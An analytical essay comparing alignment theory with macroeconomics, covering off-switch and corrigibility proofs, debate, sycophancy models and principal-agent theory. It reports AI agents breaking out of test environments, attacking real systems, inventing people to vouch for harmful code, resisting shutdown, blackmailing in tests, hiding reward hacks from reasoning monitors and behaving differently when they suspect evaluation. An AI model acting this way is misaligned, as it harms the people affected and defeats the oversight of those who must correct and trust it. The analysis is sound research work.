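This is evidence against treating language models as optimal agents, but it doesn't refute the worry about power. Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier. If squared bias falls from 7 to 0.8 and variance from 3 to 1.2, the share rises from 30 to 60 percent. An exam question also gives a model nothing to gain by pursuing a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals of their tasks were specified well, but they worry that where the training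 goal is wrong, bias would come to dominate the error as models improve.

Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, as expected. This works for exam answers, but not when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, agents took harmful actions outside the laboratory while working on assigned tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and without the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into public software and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

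For a yes-or-no behaviour like going out of bounds, the variance share of the error is one minus the behaviour's frequency, so it shows how often a model does something but not how purposeful the model is when it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 out-of-bounds runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. If a run scores 1 when the model went out of bounds and 0 when it didn't, the error is 9/43, and 79 percent of it is variance. By this measure the behaviour was mostly incoherent, but the most serious run was a sustained effort in which the agent changed its approach when people got suspicious.

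In September, Anthropic also reported four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work. In one, Mythos 5 searched for money and for accounts that it needed to complete a later step. In another, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted that run from earlier points, the model usually continued. So the same system in the same situation could either stop or continue, as Hägele and colleagues would predict, and it pursued the task competently in both cases.

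Most cases were more mundane. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and evading limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

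### Which explanation fits?

Theorists had expected some of this. An agent that looks for money to finish a puzzle fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would gather resources. Several agents treated a restriction as an obstacle to get past. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

But the counting theorems add little here because they concern agents whose final goals are more or less random, whereas these agents were trying to do what they had been asked. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. In AISI's exercise, no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems, though an agent that valued having options for their own sake would have had reasons to do both.

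Other explanations fit about as well. One is that the tasks were badly specified. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. This can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Another explanation is that the agents were genuinely confused about whether the targets were real. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning and recklessness. It looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and did not find a single cause.

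The behaviour also varies between models. In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. A theorem about most reward functions gives no reason to expect such a drop, but a change in training does. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

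The evidence that looks most like a drive for self-preservation comes from invented scenarios. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of scenarios when it faced replacement or conflicting goals, according to The Jerusalem Post. We would expect this from the counting argument if an agent were threatened with shutdown. Anthropic has since said instead that the model learned the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says newer models no longer do this. If so, that favours the explanation from text, though not decisively, because a company can also train a model to pass a well-known test.

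In simulations from the summer of 2026, Anthropic still found models acting against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model. Protecting another model doesn't obviously widen an agent's options, and models may have learned to do it from the many stories about loyal machines. A more direct test of the theorems would be to offer an agent access or resources its task does not require, vary the task, and count how often the agent takes them.

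## Do safety guarantees survive when their assumptions are slightly wrong?

Some alignment theorists try to prove that a well-designed agent would be safe, instead of predicting what a badly designed one would do. Their proofs are the closest thing in alignment to macroeconomists' equilibrium models. Most assume that everyone in the model chooses rationally and that the agent assigns the truth a nonzero probability. Real systems will meet these assumptions only roughly, so designers need to know how much of the guarantee remains when an assumption is slightly wrong.

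### The off-switch game

A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes to remove that reason by having the machine try to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. Alignment researchers call this set-up an *assistance game*. The machine can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to press the switch.

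Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human will block the action whenever it is bad. In general, if U is the action's value, the gain from deferring over the next best option is

gain = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

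Here that is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4, which matches the difference between 6 and 2. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The machine gains by deferring because a press of the switch is evidence that the action is bad. A random power cut would not be evidence about the action, so the machine would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

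Now let the human make the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, or let the machine wrongly believe that the probability of +10 is 0.95:

| Machine's probability of +10 | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 (wrong) | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The off switch still works with either mistake alone, but the two together break the guarantee because the machine then estimates that acting is worth 9 and deferring only 8.5. With these payoffs, it stops deferring once its confidence in the action exceeds the human's reliability. The human then gets 2 on average instead of 5.

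Going from 0.6 to 0.95 is a large error, and slight errors do little harm in this example. If the true probability were 0.89 and the machine estimated it at 0.91, it would stop deferring, but the human would lose only 0.1. Slight errors can do much more harm when the risk is a rare disaster. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth about −0.1, and deferring to the same fallible human is worth about 7.9. If the machine estimates the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it values acting at about 9.0 and deferring at 8.9, so it acts. An error of less than one percentage point has removed nearly all the value of the off switch, and detecting it would take hundreds of trials, a difficulty macroeconomists also faced with financial crises.

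Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that the result depends on the human. They also studied a human who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, letting the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

gain = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the machine)

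A machine has more reason to defer to a human when it is uncertain about what the human wants, and less when it is confident or the human is erratic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, but that an underconfident one will be ineffective because it can't identify which actions are worth proposing. Designers therefore can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible.

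### Other assumptions in the proof

Later researchers changed the assumptions one at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considered other models of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the machine learn the human's preferences from a list of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The human in their model can't reliably distinguish options of similar value and chooses between them more or less at random. They found that uncertainty about the human's utility is still necessary for the machine to leave its off switch alone. This uncertainty isn't sufficient, as the example with the rare disaster shows.

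Communication can also fail. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice will refuse in the tenth of cases where she would dislike the hotel. If Rob mistakes her yes for a no, or her no for a yes, just over 1 percent of the time, the gain disappears. Rob's beliefs are correct, so above that error rate, booking without asking really is better for Alice on average.

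Neth's other objection is that the machine may not value information at all. The off-switch proof resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the maximizer is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real machine should have some doubt that it will update exactly, and any such doubt means that there is some situation in which refusing information is rational. This objection is weaker than the one about mishearing, because that situation might never arise.

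The guarantee can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
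| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, because the old code does little damage on the wrong system.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. But the obvious steps towards that condition, giving the human a little more information or the assistant a little less, sometimes make the assistant defer less often. In all these games, the machine bypasses the human when it judges that doing so is better for the human. That is fine if its judgement is sound, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where it isn't.

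### When the machine's account of the goal is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines such a case. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal framework behind the off-switch game.) The machine chooses between a safe option with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2 or −50, which are equally likely and depend on something only the human knows. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine thinks the risky option's reward is 2 or 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the human advises. It is still uncertain about the human's preferences and still learns about them, but the risky option has the higher reward in every possibility it considers.

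With the sign error, the human loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the other cases can make up. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If programmers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe option first and a shutdown if the machine disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But the machine will take any route it can find where nobody can press the switch. A bonus that makes the machine indifferent to shutdown also fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

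Robust control would not help either, because the faulty machine's model omits the loss of 50. Carey concludes that an off switch should not depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors. Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, attached to a machine with no incentive to remove it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a machine within the same framework.

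Carey's later paper with Tom Everitt, *Human Control* (2023), gives four conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would want it to. The agent must know the human's values, know what the human has observed, and be able to shut itself down, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. An agent that knew this much about the human would rarely need correcting, though the conditions are sufficient and perhaps not all necessary.

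*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defends the original idea. A dog that wants to eat something it has found in the street may still prefer to drop the food once its owner tells it to. Likewise, a machine that prefers to keep running may come to prefer stopping when people ask it to, because the request is strong evidence that continuing would end badly. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects machines to ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe must justify assuming that the machines are badly confused about what people want or hardly care.

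This is a good reply to the claim that shutdown will usually be difficult, but a weaker defence of the guarantee. Carey designed the example so that the machine is badly confused, and anyone who relies on a proof of safety has to show that the real machine is not badly confused too.

The available tests partly support Thorstad. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and announced midway that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time when the instruction took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared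 in three models when they explained how to comply, or when they said that a more capable system would replace the model. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. But a model can obey a clear instruction without treating the request as evidence about its own mistakes, and no model in these tests had a harmful task to continue.

Another approach does not rely on what the machine believes about people. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Elliott Thornley's work on preferential gaps, trained simple agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learned to pick a length more or less at random and then collect as many coins as possible in that time. Thorstad objects that such an agent is as likely to choose the short run as the long one, even when the long one would bring in a thousand times as many coins.

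### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

Carey's machine keeps its error because nothing it observes could correct it. A machine with a misspecified model can also get stuck because its own behaviour produces misleading data. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined an equilibrium for such agents in 2016, and *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the data that this action generates, among the beliefs it is able to hold. If π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, Q(y | a) is the true probability of result y, and Q_θ(y | a) is the probability under belief θ, the agent settles on the θ that minimizes

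Σ π(a) Σ Q(y | a) log[ Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a) ]

Unlike rational expectations, this only requires the agent's forecasts to be as close to the truth as its possibilities allow. Xu and colleagues also use a looser concept, *rationalizability*, which covers agents that never stop switching between actions.

Their main example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honest correction with probability p_H. The model, however, can only imagine worlds in which these probabilities are θ and 1 − θ. It therefore treats every sign that users like agreement as a sign that they dislike correction. If it agrees a share s of the time, its best-fitting belief is

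θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

and it prefers agreeing whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users approve of agreement 60 percent of the time and of correction 80 percent of the time. A model that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and infers that users would approve of correction only 40 percent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A model that always corrects estimates θ at 0.2 and keeps correcting, so both habits are equilibria. If the approval rates are 30 and 40 percent instead, each habit makes the other look better, and the model switches back and forth. Honesty is the only possible outcome if users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. If the model's assumptions about users were correct, it would be enough for users to approve of correction more often than agreement.

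The comparison exaggerates the effect of misspecification alone. A model that always agrees gets no data on how users react to correction, so it could get stuck even if its beliefs allowed for every possibility. Misspecification matters when the model experiments. If it corrects users 10 percent of the time, a correctly specified model soon learns the 80 percent approval rate and changes its habit, while the misspecified one estimates θ at 0.56 and keeps agreeing.

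Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six model families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models responded to users with false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, and could only agree with them or correct them. Each run had 50 steps, and the models received the last 10 choices and scores. They were almost always honest where the theory predicts only honesty, and almost always sycophantic where it predicts only sycophancy. They switched between the two most often when both were rarely rewarded.

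That fits the theory, but someone who repeats what worked and tries something else after a failure would also switch most in those conditions. The models also learned only within the prompt, over a few dozen steps, with no change to their weights, so the results are weak evidence about why months of training leave a model sycophantic.

The second experiment supports even less. Models could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it for 100, with a loss of 100 if caught. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 percent. Models given an "overconfident" prompt exploited it nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught, while those given a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and not on the size of the rewards.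 But the models were mostly doing what their prompts told them to do. The overconfident models were told that the risk was below 10 percent and that they rarely updated this estimate, and the pessimistic models were told that the risk was above 90 percent and that safety was their highest priority.

Xu and colleagues propose to build systems that can't believe deception is safe. This amounts to giving the machine a false model that overstates the risk of deception, and the protection fails if the reward is large enough. If a successful exploit earned 10,000 points, it would be worth attempting at any risk below about 99 percent, so a machine that always put the risk at 95 percent would try it. The paper is more useful as a demonstration that rewarding honesty may not produce an honest system.

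Ordinary image classifiers provide firmer evidence that the right objective isn't enough when a machine learns imperfectly. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build such a ratio into training. Autor and colleagues got better results, judged by that same ratio, when they ignored it in training and adjusted the predictions afterwards. They argue that the ratio pushes all predictions towards pneumonia, so training rewards the network less for learning to distinguish X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't.

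### Debate

The more capable AI systems become, the harder their work will be for humans to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium.

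A weak judge could settle a dispute about a long calculation by checking a single step. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. Each debater states the value halfway through. If they disagree about that value, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes problems that would take the judge an astronomical time to solve alone.

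Perfect play may require unlimited computing power, and later proofs try to avoid this requirement. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that for some problems the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even against a far more powerful liar. A liar can still break a false claim into many parts so that nobody can find the false one. In 2025, the same researchers proposed a version in which one side breaks up the claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest side then needs about as much computing as its opponent, if the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. This guarantee therefore replaces the assumption of unlimited computing with an assumption of stability, which real arguments may not meet.

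A proof about equilibrium also doesn't show that training reaches it. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute addressed this in 2025 with a sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The system in their example does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research. The argument needs four claims: that training has made the system good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. The equilibrium proofs mainly support the second claim. The first requires the system to explore enough strategies in training, which it might avoid if it were hiding something. The fourth limits the argument to work in which a single lie can't do great damage.

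Experiments have been encouraging on tasks that suit debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker models acting as judges did so 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found mixed results that year when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. The second study is closer to the situation debate was meant for, and the better results in the first may owe a lot to quotations from the hidden text.

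### Safety from competing systems

In debate, the rules force the two systems to oppose each other. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a market could have a similar effect when no AI on offer shares the user's goals. They assume that some weighted combination of the systems' utilities comes close to the user's:

| Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

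Here u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is system i's utility, the weights wᵢ are not negative, c is a constant and ε is the largest error allowed. Suppose two drug companies each supply doctors with an AI adviser, and each adviser's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 2 points if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. If those are the only two drugs, the average of the two utilities is the patient's benefit plus 1 whichever drug the doctor picks, so the biases cancel out.

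Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees for equilibria among the providers:

- If a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action, the user does as well with the biased ones.
- A user who doesn't play strategically does nearly as well by honestly reporting what each action seems to be worth and then choosing with some randomness, so that better actions are only more likely. This requires that an aligned adviser could have taught the user roughly what each action is worth.
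- A user who evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one also does nearly as well, with no further assumption about how information is spread between user and systems.

The second guarantee is unusual because, unlike the off-switch theorem, it allows for a user of limited rationality. The third is the most practical, but it would fail if the system behaved differently during the evaluation.

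The assumption about weighted combinations seems less demanding than the assumption that one system is aligned, and Collina and colleagues found some support for it. They took a prompt representing a person's ethical views, had a model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgements on 1,000 scenarios. The best combination matched the original much better than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and real people's answers to opinion polls.

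A combination can always match a user at least as well as its best member does, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rephrasing a prompt tends to produce errors in different directions, which cancel out, but companies that train on similar data and reward similar behaviour may produce systems that all err in the same direction. If every adviser is somewhat too agreeable, for example, no weighted average of them will match a user who wants the truth. The proofs also assume that the providers compete, so they don't cover systems that collude.

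## How far does the comparison between macroeconomics and alignment hold?

Alignment researchers can learn most from macroeconomists where both use past behaviour to judge a new policy. An AI developer does this when it measures how often a model misbehaves and then changes how it trains, monitors or uses the model. If the change alters the model's behaviour, the measurement is out of date. Lucas identified the same problem in economic policy.

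### Behaviour that shifts with the policy

In a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026, Brunnermeier argued that the Lucas critique "bites twice" when the agents are AI systems. First, AI agents adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so patterns in their behaviour break down sooner. Second, economists can't apply their remedy of building models on stable tastes. An AI agent may have something like stable tastes in its weights, the numbers set during training, but nobody can translate it into human concepts.

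The argument rests on a definition of what it means to understand something. Let M be a model of a system, M′ a more detailed and correct version of it, and i an intervention, such as a new policy. M is good enough for a particular question if, for every such M′ and every intervention that the question covers,

| a(M, i) − a(M′, i) | ≤ ε

where a is the answer each model gives and ε is the error we can tolerate. The list of interventions is where Lucas's distinction between forecasting and judging a new policy comes in. Brunnermeier's example of safe ignorance is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists explained how it works only in 1971, and the explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it. But aspirin doesn't adapt to what doctors do, and AI agents can.

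Google has described a case in which a policy change broke a useful pattern. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. In one small training run, which did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Together, these figures suggest that unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

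In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose a developer counts only the shortcuts the model mentions, and can tolerate missing 15 percent of all shortcuts. By Brunnermeier's definition, this method was good enough at the start of Google's run but not at the end.

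Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. Once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The law overlaps with the Lucas critique, but the mechanism can be different. Lucas's firms changed their behaviour because they worked out what a tax credit would do. The model in Google's run didn't need to understand the penalty, because training made the penalized words rarer. A developer can avoid that problem, as Google now does, by not training on the measure. The problem Lucas described is harder to avoid, because it can arise whenever a model works out what its developers are doing.

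### Models that notice the test

AI models increasingly recognize when they are probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

This would be harmless if the model behaved the same way whether or not it believed it was being tested, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its written guidelines. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic that suggest its models don't always do so. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine a model's internal states, and a judge scores how much the model's belief that it was being tested shaped its behavior. A score of 6 or more out of 10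 means that the belief affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. We can't simply assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. So evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and without knowing which, nobody can correct for it.

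*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models faced a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only slightly, from 57 to 53 percent.

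The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The task was obviously artificial even without the warning, so 34 percent isn't the cheating rate in ordinary work. Still, testing Fable 5.2 only with the warning would have underestimated its cheating without the warning by a factor of five. One sentence changed its behaviour, which supports Brunnermeier's claim that AI agents adapt quickly. But Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the same sentence, so the claim is true of only some systems.

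The claim that nobody can read AI agents' motives fairly describes most current practice, but it is too strong as a prediction. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but Anthropic's audits also rely on reading internal states. Lucas wanted motives that stay fixed when policy changes, and these methods fall short of that because they detect only a signal that accompanies cheating. If developers trained a model to avoid producing the signal, it might learn to cheat without it.

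Human motives may not be fixed either. The blog post *Why bother with microfoundations* (2012) questions whether microfoundations answer the Lucas critique, because economic policy may change people's appetite for risk, which most models treat as constant. People and AI systems therefore differ partly in how much their motives change, not only in whether they change.

Brunnermeier mentions another difference only in passing. AI developers often retrain a model specifically to change its tastes, so the most stable thing left to model may be the training process itself. Developers know that process in detail because they wrote it, but they can't yet predict well what kind of agent it will produce.

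### Does alignment rely on a single framework?

Critics of macroeconomics complained that nearly everyone worked on one kind of model, and the same seems to be true of alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and classifies 87 percent as using utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly.

The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers largely explains this figure. They began with four highly cited papers, all about training models on human feedback or preferences, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They then discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. The usual way to train a model on human feedback is to fit a reward function to people's choices and then train the model to earn a high reward. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this method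 has utility maximization built in, so it is not surprising that most of their sample uses utility maximization.

The judgement was also somewhat subjective. Two people assessed each paper, and they agreed on this question 84 percent of the time. If each had said yes at random to 87 percent of the papers, they would still have agreed 77 percent of the time.

The review tells us little about *agent foundations*, the branch of alignment theory that studies idealized agents such as AIXI. Researchers in this field had little reason to cite papers on training chatbots, so the review's sample probably missed most of their work. The review's figure also concerns a different assumption, since, as Turner argued, a model trained with reward need not pursue it. Agent-foundations researchers also often argue about whether capable agents must be maximizers, as in the dispute over preferences with gaps.

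Smart and colleagues have better evidence that practical alignment research depends on a few shared assumptions about people. They found that 82 percent of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Many also used the same dataset or the same list of goals for an AI, which was to be helpful, honest and harmless. If people's choices between two answers are a poor guide to what they value, most of these papers have the same fault, and agreement between them would not reveal it. Smart and colleagues complain that researchers have started to mistake idealizations about human values for the values themselves, much like Caballero's complaint about macroeconomists.

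### An earlier attempt to borrow from economics

Alignment researchers have borrowed economists' models before. The Lucas critique has come up in an Alignment Forum post, *Macroeconomics, The Lucas Critique, Microfoundations, and Modeling in General*. The most developed attempt, though, uses the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as a worker, whose interests differ and whose actions are hard to observe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the instructions we give an AI to a contract that doesn't cover every case, such as an order for peas that doesn't specify what happens if they are rotten. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) applies the same theory to groups of language models that delegate work to one another.

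These models give economists a measure of how much delegation costs. An *agency rent* is what an agent earns beyond the minimum needed to get the work done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project succeeds 90 percent of the time if a worker tries hard and 50 percent of the time otherwise. Trying hard costs the worker the equivalent of $40, and the employer sees only whether the project succeeds. If the worker has no savings and so can't pay a fine, the employer has to offer a bonus w for success that makes the effort worthwhile:

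0.9w − 40 ≥ 0.5w

The bonus must be at least $100. The worker then earns $90 on average for $40 worth of effort, so the rent is $50.

The economist Robin Hanson used this theory against Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems seek influence and humans gradually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that this fear doesn't fit economists' models of agency failure, which typically imply modest rents rather than a catastrophe. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuses, and Armstrong thought we couldn't count on them to do so with powerful AI.

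In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute in detail and consulted several economists. They concluded that the economic models provide little evidence either way. Christiano told them that the scenario didn't need unusually high rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and use the resulting influence later. Principal-agent models don't cover what agents do with their earnings. If a worker saves up, buys a gun and shoots the employer, for example, the models don't count the damage as an agency rent.

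The models are even less informative about accidents, in which an AI does something harmful that nobody had thought of. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action the agent could take. They therefore "assume, rather than show" that this danger is absent, as Carlier and Davidson put it. The standard macroeconomic models of 2007 had the same fault, since they assumed that bank runs would not happen.

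Some economists model how a principal should restrict an agent's options, which for an AI would mean confining it. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that these models assume the restrictions work, and events have since made that assumption look doubtful. According to Brunnermeier, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AI models in a cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, although OpenAI had meant to block direct access. The AI models then broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to the test.

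Carlier and Davidson found other obstacles. Small changes in the assumptions of a principal-agent model can completely change its conclusions. The models also rarely feature an agent that is smarter than its principal. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. A reader noted that they hadn't described how they searched, which matters because much of their argument is about what economists have not studied.

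Hanson objected in the comments that people could make the same complaint about any theory, since every theory's conclusions depend on its assumptions. Hanson also said that real employers are often unaware of what their workers could do, so anyone who thinks this makes existing models useless should produce better ones. Carlier and Davidson had considered such a model. They expected its conclusions to follow almost immediately from what the modeller assumed the agent could do, and nobody knows what to assume about a superintelligence. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow almost immediately from its assumptions, and it is still useful.

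Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful. But a model is only evidence against a danger if the danger could have appeared in it, and on that point Carlier and Davidson have the better argument. They were more optimistic about using new models to estimate rents. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition between them could keep rents low, but rents could rise if the systems' work becomes harder to check. (The researcher Wei Dai got them to weaken one claim by pointing out that competition can eliminate rents. In the example above, rival workers who could borrow would pay up to $50 for the job.)

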